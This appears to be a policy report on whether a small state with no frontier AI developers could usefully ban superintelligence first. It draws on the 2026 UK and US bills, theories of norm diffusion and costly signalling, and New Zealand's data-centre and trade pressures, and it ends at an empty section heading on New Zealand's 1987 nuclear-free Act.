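# Whether a small country without frontier AI companies could usefully ban superintelligence first

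## What a superintelligence ban would mean in a country that builds no frontier AI

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would exceed human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence, which could equal human reasoning and which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also describes as theoretical. In September 2026, legislators in the United Kingdom and the United States introduced bills that would make it a crime to build superintelligence, mainly because of concerns about controlling it. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the British bill, told Parliament that nobody in industry or government knows how to keep a superintelligent AI under human control, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent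 Masons.

Britain and the United States both have leading AI developers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and most of the others are American. Most countries have none, which raises the question of whether a small country could do any good by banning superintelligence first when nobody on its territory could build it anyway.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary now. In this report, a small state is a country with little military or market power and no company that trains frontier models. It can still be rich or fairly populous. A symbolic ban is a law against something that nobody in the country is doing or is about to do, whether or not the law achieves anything.

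### Where frontier AI comes from

At the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the Costa Rican co-chair of the safety session said that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, China produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13 (*Thematic discussion 3*). The United States and China together produced 88 percent of the total. Thirteen models cannot have come from many more than thirteen countries, so the great majority of countries produced none.

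Computing power is even more concentrated. Among the 500 largest known AI clusters (groups of chips that work together to train or run models), the United States held roughly 75 percent of the capacity, China held another 15 percent, and all other countries shared the remaining 10 percent.

The co-chair named no source for these numbers, and a count of "notable" models depends on which models the person counting considers notable. Since a notable model need not be a frontier one, even fewer countries probably build frontier models. The co-chair also cited a preliminary scientific assessment which found that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, have no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. A typical small state therefore has no role in the industry and often none in the talks about it, and its own laws are one of the few things it fully controls.

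### The British bill

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, drafted the British bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, which introduces the text, presents a domestic ban as a first step toward an international agreement. Sobel presented the bill on 8 September 2026. The provisions below come from ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft it published beforehand. Sobel's version may differ in places, although the definition that Pinsent Masons quote from it is nearly identical.

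That definition counts an AI system as an "artificial superintelligence system" if it can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The test is power over the state and makes no mention of human intelligence, so a system that was mediocre at most intellectual work but could disable the police and the army would meet it.

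The central offence is developing such a system, or helping to develop one, intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. Deploying or operating one is a separate offence. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code is a defence to a charge of intentional development.

The draft also reaches well below superintelligence, through what it calls precursors:

- **Resources.** The home secretary must list computing power as a precursor resource, and could then require large suppliers to keep a register of who uses it and how much.
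- **Skills.** Four abilities count as warning signs when an AI system has them independently of human direction: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against material improvement in any of these.
- **Accelerants.** Intentional work on automating AI research itself would be a crime.

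These provisions make the central offence easier to prove. If a developer's work leads to a material improvement in a precursor skill, the court presumes that the work carried a substantial risk of producing superintelligence. A company that trained a much better hacking model could therefore have part of the case for recklessness presumed against it, even if it had come nowhere near superintelligence in the ordinary sense.

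An individual could go to prison for life. A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further daily fines if it carried on. The court would have to order the relevant models, data, code and hardware forfeited and, normally, destroyed. But an offence requires activity in the United Kingdom, so building superintelligence wholly abroad would not break this law.

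The government would also have to "seek to secure" an agreement whose main purpose was a worldwide prohibition. Under the draft, this agreement should include verification and inspection, a way for other states to join later, and measures to induce reluctant states to join. Ministers would have to convene or co-convene an international meeting at least once every six months and report to Parliament each year on their progress.

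### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

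The bill's wording seems to have changed during September. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The Associated Press report on the bill's unveiling, ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), has only "exceeds". The difference is important because a ban on systems that match humans would also cover artificial general intelligence.

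The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. As in Britain, there is a second prohibition. Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill, explains in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that it would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. According to Roll Call, others include a system's capacity to deceive humans, modify its own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

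There would also be a temporary pause on advanced AI, which, according to Stan, means systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more computing operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason reports that the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. Under the early summary, companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The new department would have to work with the State Department toward international agreements that ban superintelligence, and Sanders and Casar list coordination with allies and export controls among the means.

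A small state could copy the British treaty clause almost word for word, since any government can convene a meeting. The American clause would work only for a country that has something to withhold, because export controls on AI chips have no effect if the country makes no chips.

### No country has gone first yet

Neither bill looks likely to become law soon. Sobel's is a private member's bill, which an individual legislator introduces without government backing, and such bills very rarely pass. More than 70 MPs and peers asked for government support, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). It has not ruled out narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The American bill went to a Republican-controlled Congress, where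 it faced "long odds", according to the ABC News report, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. By November Casar was already talking about a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI.

No other country appears to have enacted a ban by early December 2026. News coverage includes bills and announcements of bills, but no statute. ControlAI has claimed that even a separate amendment Sobel supports, which requires much less than a ban, could be the first text anywhere to define superintelligence in law (ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). A small country could still be the first to enact a ban, though perhaps not for long, because ControlAI is also working with legislators in other countries on similar prohibitions.

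### The case for a small first mover

The case for a small country to take that position rests on four premises:

1. A country with no frontier developer can pass a ban cheaply.
2. Its law changes something outside its borders.
3. Enough other states follow to make the development of superintelligence illegitimate.
4. That loss of legitimacy constrains those who are able to build superintelligence, and does so in time.

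The first premise is appealing because it avoids an objection often raised in larger countries. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, resist a mandatory pause at home unless an international agreement comes with it. The usual worry is that rivals would continue development. A country with no frontier developer has no lead to lose, so the objection has much less force there.

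How much the ban would disrupt a small state, however, depends on the drafting. A law against superintelligence alone would disturb no business there, but one that copied the American precursor clause could disturb many. That clause covers possession and deployment, and the sponsors' own press release, which Reason quotes, describes today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research. Hospitals, banks and programmers who rely on such models could be in breach. The British draft would restrict users less, because its ban on operation covers only superintelligence itself and most of its precursor rules apply to developers and suppliers of computing power. But if a small state replaced "the United Kingdom" with its own name in the draft's definition, the law would cover less capable systems, since a small police force is easier to overwhelm than a large one and some small states,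 such as Costa Rica, have no army.

The second and third premises concern influence. ControlAI's strategy of a domestic ban first and an agreement later relies on similar premises, but the group is applying it in Britain, which has a large diplomatic service and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Supporters of a small country banning first need the strategy to work without those advantages. They can point to New Zealand's 1987 nuclear-free Act and the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) as cases where states without the weapon tried to change how others regarded it.

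The industry's concentration starts to weaken the argument at Premise 4. If two countries hold nine tenths of the largest clusters' computing power, almost any number of other states could agree among themselves without including anyone who matters for the outcome. At least one of the two governments is openly hostile to the idea. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, as Roll Call reported. But concentration also means that a norm reaching only two governments and a handful of companies would cover nearly everyone it needed to.

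The argument needs every premise to hold, which becomes much less likely as uncertain premises add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that premise 2 has one chance in two of holding, premise 3 one in five if premise 2 holds, and premise 4 one in five if premise 3 holds. The chance that all three hold is then 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 2 percent. A supporter can fairly reply that a 2 percent chance would easily justify an afternoon of parliamentary time, if the thing a ban might prevent is as bad as Sobel and Sanders believe. That reply depends heavily on premise 1, though, and any loss of access to AI or strain in relations with the United States could come much sooner and much more surely than the benefit.

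A supporter who gives up premise 4 can still make a weaker claim, that the law could be useful even if it never constrains anyone able to build superintelligence. At the July dialogue, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, warned that developers may move their activities to jurisdictions with weaker oversight (United Nations). A small state's ban might discourage developers from moving there if a large country later passed its own ban. It could also give later negotiators a definition and a set of offences that a legislature had already debated.

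A ban might instead bring benefits at home. The British draft would require the government to plan for a superintelligence built "within or outside the United Kingdom", including how to keep public services and infrastructure running, and to rehearse those plans every six months. Such plans would be useful even in a country with no influence over whoever builds superintelligence. But a government can write emergency plans without banning anything, just as it can make diplomatic statements about AI without passing a law. The weaker claim therefore supports a ban only if the ban adds something that the plans and statements would not.

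## How small states change what other states regard as acceptable

A small country cannot enforce a superintelligence ban abroad, so the ban's influence depends on other governments changing their view of what a respectable state does. Political scientists study such shifts as changes in norms. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) use the usual definition of a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as "state" or, more narrowly, "liberal state".

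Nobody can observe a norm directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look at what governments feel they have to justify. In the 1990s American officials kept explaining why the United States needed landmines in South Korea, which they would not have had to do if nobody had objected to landmines. A norm can therefore exist while a powerful state is breaking it, and a small country's ban could help create a norm against superintelligence even if it stopped nobody from building it.

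### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation, with a tipping point between the first two. One of their main examples is votes for women.

Norms emerge because people work for them, and Finnemore and Sikkink call these people norm entrepreneurs. They name a problem, dramatise it, and argue against the existing norm. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and to promote the first Geneva Convention. He had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from and, usually, some governments willing to adopt the norm early.

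A new norm can take a very long time to emerge. The Seneca Falls women's rights convention met in 1848, and it took until 1930 for twenty states to give women the vote. New Zealand, Australia and Finland went first, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later. This precedent is encouraging for a small country that wants to lead, but New Zealand's example was not enough by itself, since no country before 1930 adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations.

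After the tipping point, other states follow much more easily. About 48 countries gave women the vote in the twenty years after 1930, including countries where nobody was pressing for it. In this cascade, governments, international organisations and campaigners praise states that comply and criticise those that do not, and sometimes use sanctions or rewards. Finnemore and Sikkink think that governments comply partly because a bad reputation abroad weakens them at home, and partly because leaders want their country to belong and want to be well thought of. Gilardi (2012) points out in *Transnational diffusion* that the burden of proof also moves. Early on, supporters have to show that the new rule is needed and workable, but later the opponents have to explain themselves.

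A norm is internalised when people stop arguing about it, just as few people now debate whether women should vote. Professional training helps at this stage because it teaches people what members of their profession do not do. An internalised norm against superintelligence would mean a generation of AI engineers who would not consider building it.

### How many states, and which ones

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of the world's states have adopted it. In 1930, a third was roughly twenty states. By May 1997, sixty states, again about a third, supported a landmine ban, and well over a hundred signed the Ottawa treaty that December.

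The United Nations has 193 members, so reaching a third now takes 65. More than half have fewer than 10 million people, according to *Small State Foreign Policy* (Thorhallsson and Steinsson, 2017). Countries of that size could therefore reach the one-third threshold by themselves, with about thirty to spare.

The threshold is only a rough regularity. Finnemore and Sikkink call it tentative and say that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to predict when one will. They suggest a treaty's entry into force as another sign of critical mass, but negotiators choose how many ratifications that requires. The TPNW required 50, about a quarter of the UN's membership, and reached that number without any nuclear-armed state.

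Which states adopt the norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot properly achieve its goal without that state. A country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to banning them. France and Britain made landmines, and their decision in mid-1997 to support the treaty may have helped set off the cascade later that year.

For superintelligence, the United States and China are critical because they dominate in models and computing power. Britain may be critical too, because of Google DeepMind, and so may countries that supply advanced chips or the machines for making them. A small state with no AI developer usually isn't critical, just as a country with no landmines isn't critical to a landmine ban. Sixty-five or even 165 such states could ban superintelligence without including the United States or China, where most frontier AI is built.

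Ritchie and Kmentt (2021), in *Universalising the TPNW*, note that the main possessors of chemical weapons helped to negotiate the convention banning them, and that the main producers of ozone-depleting chemicals helped to negotiate the Montreal Protocol. Both treaties now have nearly universal membership. By contrast, the nuclear-armed states opposed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), and a superintelligence treaty among small states would probably face similar opposition at first from the states with frontier AI companies.

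Finnemore and Sikkink do not argue that every critical state must agree before a norm can spread. The United States refused to join the landmine treaty, and the norm against landmines spread anyway. I think the comparison between landmines and superintelligence is weakest on this point.

Each country that gives up landmines reduces the number of people maimed, whatever other countries do. But if Sobel is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, one built in a single country would endanger all the others, so a ban would have to include every state capable of building it. Partial agreement might still delay its development if the remaining country felt less pressure to hurry without a close rival.

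Finnemore and Sikkink say that moral stature can also make a state critical. Their example is South Africa, whose support for the landmine treaty under Nelson Mandela carried great weight, especially in Africa. A small state could gain influence in the same way, but few governments have a leader with Mandela's moral stature.

A small country's ban could also influence other states in a more ordinary way, through their domestic politics, because campaigners in the minority at home often cite foreign norms to strengthen their case. If a small country passed a ban, ControlAI could ask British MPs to make Britain the second country to do so, which is an easier request than asking them to go first. The example would help Casar less in Washington, where the usual worry is what China would do.

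### What small states have and what they lack

Thorhallsson and Steinsson write that small states have little military power, few diplomats and little specialised knowledge, and that they lack the resources for side payments, the unrelated favours that larger states use to win votes in a negotiation. As an extreme case, they cite a report that newly independent Tuvalu had only two citizens with university degrees working in the country. Convening a meeting on superintelligence every six months, as the British draft requires, would occupy a good part of a very small foreign ministry's staff.

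Small states make up for some of their disadvantages by concentrating on one or two issues, building coalitions and cultivating a good image. They prefer multilateral organisations, which let them conduct diplomacy with fewer resources and partly constrain large states. Their diplomats also tend to be freer to act without consulting a large bureaucracy. But small states have no common interest that makes them natural allies, except on questions about state size, so somebody would have to build a coalition against superintelligence country by country.

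Long (2017), in *Small states, great power?*, distinguishes three kinds of power a small state can have. Intrinsic power comes from something the state has, such as a crucial commodity or a strategic location. Derivative power comes from its relationship with a great power, and collective power comes from working with other states. A country with no AI industry will rarely have much intrinsic power over AI. It might persuade officials in Washington or Beijing to listen, but a campaign for a ban would rely mainly on collective power.

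A good reputation can help a small state change what other states regard as acceptable. *Scandinavia in World Politics* (Ingebritsen, 2006) argues that the Scandinavian countries have become norm entrepreneurs because they have the legitimacy and the domestic political attributes to play an important part abroad. *Ideas and Norms in Swedish Peace Policy* (Björkdahl, 2013) examines how Sweden promoted the prevention of violent conflict as a norm in the European Union and the UN. A country with no AI companies has a further advantage, since nobody can accuse it of trying to protect them, although critics can reply that it is giving nothing up.

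The Scandinavian cases may not transfer well to other small states. Finnemore and Sikkink report that norms spread more easily from countries that others regard as successful models, which favours Norway over a poor country with the same law. *Fantasy, Distinction, Shame* takes a less flattering view of the Nordic reputation, treating it as a brand. A selfish motive would not make a norm wrong, but a government that mainly wanted the credit might pass its ban without spending years persuading other states to follow.

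### Setting an example, campaigning and being copied

A small country might lead on superintelligence by banning it at home, by campaigning for a treaty, or by having other countries copy its ban. A domestic ban needs only the country's own parliament, but whether other countries copy it is up to their governments. Campaigning takes diplomats and usually years of work. A country can campaign without a domestic ban, though having one protects it from the charge of hypocrisy.

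Researchers call copying of this kind diffusion. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett's *Introduction* (2006) says it occurs when earlier choices in other countries systematically affect a government's decision. Similar laws in several countries do not prove diffusion, because the governments may have acted independently or responded to the same pressure. ControlAI is working with legislators in several countries, so similar bans there could all result from its campaign rather than from the first country's example.

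Simmons and colleagues describe four ways policies spread between countries: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. In coercion, a powerful state or organisation imposes a policy on others, often by attaching conditions to something they want. The International Monetary Fund does this with loans and the European Union with membership, but a small state has nothing comparable to offer or withhold.

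Competition spreads policies through investment and exports. If one country cuts its corporate tax, its rivals may cut theirs to avoid losing business. Competition can also raise standards, as when carmakers met California's strict emission rules to keep access to its market. Gilardi explains that this "California effect" depends on the market being important. A symbolic ban moves no investment, so other countries have no commercial reason to respond. If the ban drove AI businesses away, neighbouring countries would have a reason not to copy it.

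Learning means that governments use other countries' experience to estimate what a policy would do. In the idealised version they follow Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

If a small country without frontier developers bans superintelligence and its economy does fine, that should hardly change anyone's mind about whether a ban would do much economic harm to a country that has them. The small country's economy would probably have been fine either way. Other governments could still learn whether the ban's definition of superintelligence was workable, whether hospitals and banks lost access to useful AI, and whether voters cared.

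States learn more from a policy when an unlikely government adopts it. Gilardi cites research showing that rich countries were more likely to cut corporate taxes after left-wing governments abroad had done so, presumably because such governments would not cut them without good evidence. A country with no AI industry is about the least surprising place for a superintelligence ban, so other states would learn less from a ban there.

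Emulation is the mechanism a small state is most likely to trigger. Governments adopt a policy because it seems to be what a good state does, whatever its practical effects. Simmons and colleagues describe how many countries ratified labour treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but welfare spending then rose only in the developed ones. A ban on something nobody in the country is building would be even easier to adopt. But governments tend to emulate countries they see as peers, often those that share their language, history or religion. A small state's ban would therefore probably spread first to other small states, which would help to reach the one-third threshold but would not bring in the critical states.

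Countries can copy each other's laws very literally. Gilardi recounts that Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens so closely that its law referred to the Mexican constitution and put Venezuela itself on the list. Many countries might similarly copy the text of the first superintelligence ban, including any mistakes in it.

The evidence for emulation is mixed. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons found strong support for both emulation and competition in a set of studies on the spread of market reforms and democracy, and less support for fully rational learning. But a study of investment treaties from the same research programme found no sign that countries copied others with the same language, region or colonial past. Gilardi adds that researchers often measure emulation by counting earlier adopters, and that others have used the same kind of count to measure learning or competition. A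 ban on superintelligence also differs considerably from tax policy and investment treaties, so findings about them may not apply to it.

### Failed norms and organised opponents

Accounts of norm entrepreneurs draw heavily on campaigns that succeeded, which makes success look more likely than it is. Suppose a hundred norms each had a small country among their first adopters, and only ten spread around the world. Going first would have worked one time in ten, but someone who studied only those ten norms would see it work every time. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that many norms never reach a tipping point. For example, the temperance campaign against alcohol was powerful, and many of its organisers also worked against slavery or for women's suffrage, but it failed internationally.

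One explanation is that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to harm is short. Landmines fit this description well, and campaigners used graphic pictures of the injuries. Superintelligence fits it only partly. The feared harm is extreme, but there are no victims to photograph, and people dispute every step between training a model and a catastrophe. Clear and specific norms also tend to spread more easily, but the British and American bills define superintelligence differently.

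Finnemore and Sikkink cite the political scientist Richard Price, who disputes that a norm's content determines whether it succeeds. He argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, and that their association with poison, which was already prohibited, helped sustain the ban on them. If Price is right, supporters of a superintelligence ban might benefit from connecting it to a prohibition that governments already accept.

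Opponents of a new norm also organise. *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (Bloomfield, 2015) calls them "antipreneurs". They have an advantage early on, while the burden of proof is on those who want change. For superintelligence, they include the American president, who has attacked global control of AI at the UN. Opponents may also be able to use the mechanisms that a small state cannot. A government that controls access to chips or models could make access conditional on a small country dropping its ban, or reward a neighbour for not copying it.

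## What "nothing to lose" means, and whether a cheap ban persuades anyone

The case for a small first mover assumes that a country with no frontier developer would give up little by passing a ban. Such a country has no frontier AI industry to lose, but it may want foreign investment in data centres, it almost certainly uses foreign models, and it may sell a lot to the United States.

New Zealand's government had already decided to stay out of frontier AI development, the business that a ban would close. *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the plan from the business ministry, MBIE, says that building large general-purpose models often costs hundreds of millions of dollars and favours big economies, so the country should concentrate on using AI. A government with that plan would give up almost no future frontier industry by passing a ban.

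### Data centres

A country can host frontier AI without having a company that develops it. Datagrid plans to build an AI data centre at Makarewa in Southland, New Zealand, for about NZ$3.5 billion. It would use around 6 percent of the country's electricity, second only to an aluminium smelter, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Who gains from Southland's massive new AI data centre?* *Meridian buys stake in Datagrid's Southland AI hub* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in late November that the project has its planning consents but still needs a final investment decision. Its planned capacity is now 300 megawatts.

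A law that banned only superintelligence would hardly affect Datagrid, but one that also restricted large training runs could. The site is meant for training models as well as running them, according to w.media's *Datagrid secures approval for New Zealand's first AI factory in Southland* (2026). Suppose New Zealand copied the American bill's pause on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations. If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 300 megawatts would run about 200,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, together they would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about a day and a half. The pause would stop customers from using the whole site for any training run longer than that.

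Losing the project would cost New Zealand much less than NZ$3.5 billion, since much of that money would presumably go on imported chips. In *AI is for Act Immediately!*, an opinion piece in a student magazine, Schenk (2026) puts the number of permanent jobs at 50 to 80. Someone else could also use the electricity. The power company Meridian has a more direct interest, since it paid US$30 million for 11.27 percent of Datagrid and signed an option agreement to supply 140 megawatts for 15 years.

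A ban could also deter investors it doesn't apply to, if they took it as a sign of stricter laws to come. MBIE makes the general point that businesses invest more in AI when they trust the rules to stay stable. Datagrid hasn't made its final decision, so a ban's timing could matter as much as its wording.

### Access to foreign models

Countries that build no frontier models have to import them. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download and run. New Zealand's government cites an estimate from Microsoft, which sells generative AI, that the technology could add NZ$76 billion to the economy by 2038, or more than 15 percent of GDP. A narrow ban would leave most of any such gain intact. A ban on possessing models with "precursor" abilities would put more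 of that gain at risk, since 67 percent of larger New Zealand businesses in a 2024 survey already used some form of AI.

Even a narrow ban could do the country more harm over time, because its definition would stay the same while models improved. If a supplier's newest model came close to the definition, the supplier might leave a small market rather than risk prosecution. The country would then lose access to the best models while its neighbours kept theirs. Keeping out a system that its makers cannot control would do little to protect Southland once that system was running in California, which weakens a supporter's possible reply that nobody should want access to such a system.

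### Retaliation by the United States

Since 2025 the American government has treated other countries' taxes and rules for technology companies as trade disputes. Under the presidential memorandum *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025), the United States will respond with tariffs and other measures to foreign burdens it considers discriminatory or disproportionate. Officials must consider, among other things, regulations that "could inhibit the growth or intended operation" of American companies. That wording is broad enough to cover many AI laws.

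President Trump's threats have grown since then. In August 2025 he told countries with digital taxes or regulations to expect higher tariffs and export restrictions on American technology and chips, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes*. For a project like Datagrid, losing the chips would be worse than any tariff. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) reported that in June 2026 he threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals.

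Some of the pressure has gone beyond threats:

- **Canada.** On a Friday in June 2025, Trump ended trade talks with Canada over its digital tax. Canada withdrew the tax that Sunday, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Drops Tax That Infuriated Trump to Restart Talks* (2025).
- **Individual Europeans.** In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of leading efforts to make American platforms censor Americans. They included activists as well as people from non-governmental organisations, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. bars five Europeans it says pressured tech firms* (2025).
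- **The European Union.** In July 2026 the EU fined Google €890 million under its digital competition rules. Trump announced a trade investigation the next day, as Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, reported. By October the United States was refusing to lower tariffs on European steel unless the EU enforced those rules less strictly, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026).

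In May 2025, before facing any retaliation, New Zealand dropped a bill for a 3 percent digital services tax, which would have raised about NZ$100 million a year according to the NZ Herald's *NZ scraps $100m a year tax after Donald Trump's 'extortion' claims* (2025). Newstalk ZB's *Revenue Minister admits Trump played a part in scrapping Digital Services Tax* (2025) reported that the revenue minister, Simon Watts, said he preferred an international solution but acknowledged that the government had considered developments in the United States. Pakistan suspended a similar tax that July. Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade policy, found fewer than half as many developments in such taxes in the eight months after the memorandum as in the eight months before.

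Larger economies have resisted more. Britain kept its digital tax in its trade deal with the United States, and in November 2026 EU leaders were still open to a digital levy despite the threats, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026). *The New Containment Doctrine*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the American strategy as an attempt to stop other countries from copying European digital rules, and reports success mainly with small economies. If a small state hoped other small states would copy its superintelligence ban, it would be relying on the countries that have been easiest to deter.

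Most of these disputes were about money, and none was about banning superintelligence. The nearest parallel is South Korea, where American trade policy became a significant issue for the people writing detailed rules under the country's AI law, according to MLex's *Trump trade policy now big issue for South Korea's AI policy making*. Unlike a digital tax, which takes revenue from Google every year, a narrow ban in a country with no developer would take nothing from anyone, so retaliation seems unlikely at first. It would become more likely if the law kept American models out, or if the government campaigned hard for a treaty that Trump has already denounced.

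The premise that a small country has nothing to lose therefore holds for a narrow law that its government does not push very hard abroad. But other governments have the most reason to ignore that kind of ban.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

When a government passes a ban, other governments have to guess whether it is sincere. Cheap talk is a message that requires no sacrifice or commitment, so an insincere sender can send it as easily as a sincere one. A costly signal is an act that requires a sacrifice, which people with a conviction will make but others usually will not.

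The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, employers cannot tell which applicants are able, but able people find it easier to complete a degree. A degree can therefore identify them even if it taught them nothing. If everyone found the degree equally hard, employers could not use it to tell applicants apart, however hard it was.

The political scientist James Fearon applied this to diplomacy in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). He distinguished two ways for a government to make its word credible. It can sink costs by paying upfront for something, such as mobilising troops, or tie its hands, for example with a public promise that voters will punish it for breaking.

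An example with invented numbers shows how much the cost of a ban could matter. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a government is truly convinced that superintelligence is dangerous. If a ban is free, convinced governments pass it 90 percent of the time, and unconvinced ones pass it 60 percent of the time because it looks good. If the ban is costly, the rates are 70 percent and 5 percent. Among 1,000 such governments, 300 would be convinced and 700 would not:

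| | Convinced governments that pass it | Unconvinced governments that pass it | Chance that a government that passes it is convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free ban | 270 | 420 | 270 ÷ 690 = 39% |
| Costly ban | 210 | 35 | 210 ÷ 245 = 86% |

A ban that requires no sacrifice raises the observer's estimate of the probability that the government is convinced from 30 percent to only 39 percent. A ban that requires a sacrifice raises it to 86 percent, even though fewer convinced governments pass one.

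With the same numbers, a government with nothing to lose would reveal more about its views by refusing a ban than by passing one. Only 30 convinced governments would refuse, compared with 280 unconvinced ones, so about 10 percent of those refusing would be convinced. That could help campaigners decide which governments to stop courting, but it does little for the country that passes the ban.

A ban that requires sacrifice also has a limited effect on what others believe about AI itself. An official in Washington who was 86 percent sure that a small government was sincere could still think it was mistaken, because a government with no AI laboratory has no inside knowledge of how dangerous the technology is. Its willingness to make a sacrifice is better evidence that it will keep campaigning than that AI is dangerous.

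A small state could deliberately give up more for its ban. It could refuse to host large training runs, pay for research on how to verify a treaty, or accept a quarrel with the United States, as New Zealand did over nuclear ships after 1985. Spence's point about differences in cost applies here too. If New Zealand turned Datagrid away, observers might reasonably put it down to local politics, because Schenk and others object to the project's use of groundwater and the removal of a wetland. A government that did not care about superintelligence could make the same decision. Money for treaty verification would be easier to interpret, since there is little other reason to spend it.

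### What a free ban can still do

Supporters can reply that having nothing at stake makes a small country a better host for negotiations. American and Chinese officials might each suspect that the other side's proposal to limit training was a plan to slow their own companies down, but they wouldn't have that reason to distrust Costa Rica.

This is a good argument for small states as hosts, but it gives them little reason to pass a ban. Costa Rica co-chaired the safety session of the UN's dialogue in July 2026 without having passed one. According to Chatham House, Costa Rica also suggested that countries aim for a minimum level of compatibility between their AI rules by 2027. Chatham House thinks this could include shared terminology and compatible incident reports. A ban might make a country less welcome as a host, because it would have taken a side on the main question before the talks began.

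A ban that requires no sacrifice can also help other governments coordinate. A statement that is easy to make is still believable when the speaker has no reason to mislead, as when two people meet in a narrow corridor and one says which side she will take. Some governments may already want a ban but be unwilling to go first or alone. A law with a date and a definition gives them something specific to join, and it hardly matters whether the country that passed it was sincere. This argument holds only for governments that already want roughly the same thing. A government that wants to build superintelligence before its rivals would have no reason to join.

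The argument that a ban could serve as a legal model depends least on the sincerity of the country passing it. A clear definition is just as useful to a later legislature if the parliament that wrote it wanted only good publicity. But anyone can already copy the British draft, so a small country would have to improve on it. For instance, it could work out how a definition based on overpowering the armed forces should apply in a country that has none. A government that expects never to enforce its law can pass it easily but has little incentive to do this work, so the quality of the model may suffer.

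A law binds later governments more than a speech does. A new minister can stop repeating a speech, but repealing a law usually takes a public debate and a vote. In Fearon's terms, the ban ties the country's hands. A ban that requires no sacrifice today may harm the country later if the United States objects or the best models come within the ban's definition.

The digital taxes suggest that legislation binds a government fairly weakly. New Zealand's Labour government introduced its tax bill in 2023, and the next government withdrew it before it became law. Canada's tax was already law, but the government gave it up within two days of its trade talks ending. Britain's tax survived, so legislation can hold, but whether it does seems to depend on how much pressure the country can withstand.

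The reply is therefore only partly right. Politicians who pass a ban with no immediate drawbacks may be out of office before it hurts anyone, so passing it still reveals little about them. Other governments would learn more if a later government kept the law after the US government had threatened tariffs over it.

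## A ban in domestic law: New Zealand's nuclear-free Act of 1987

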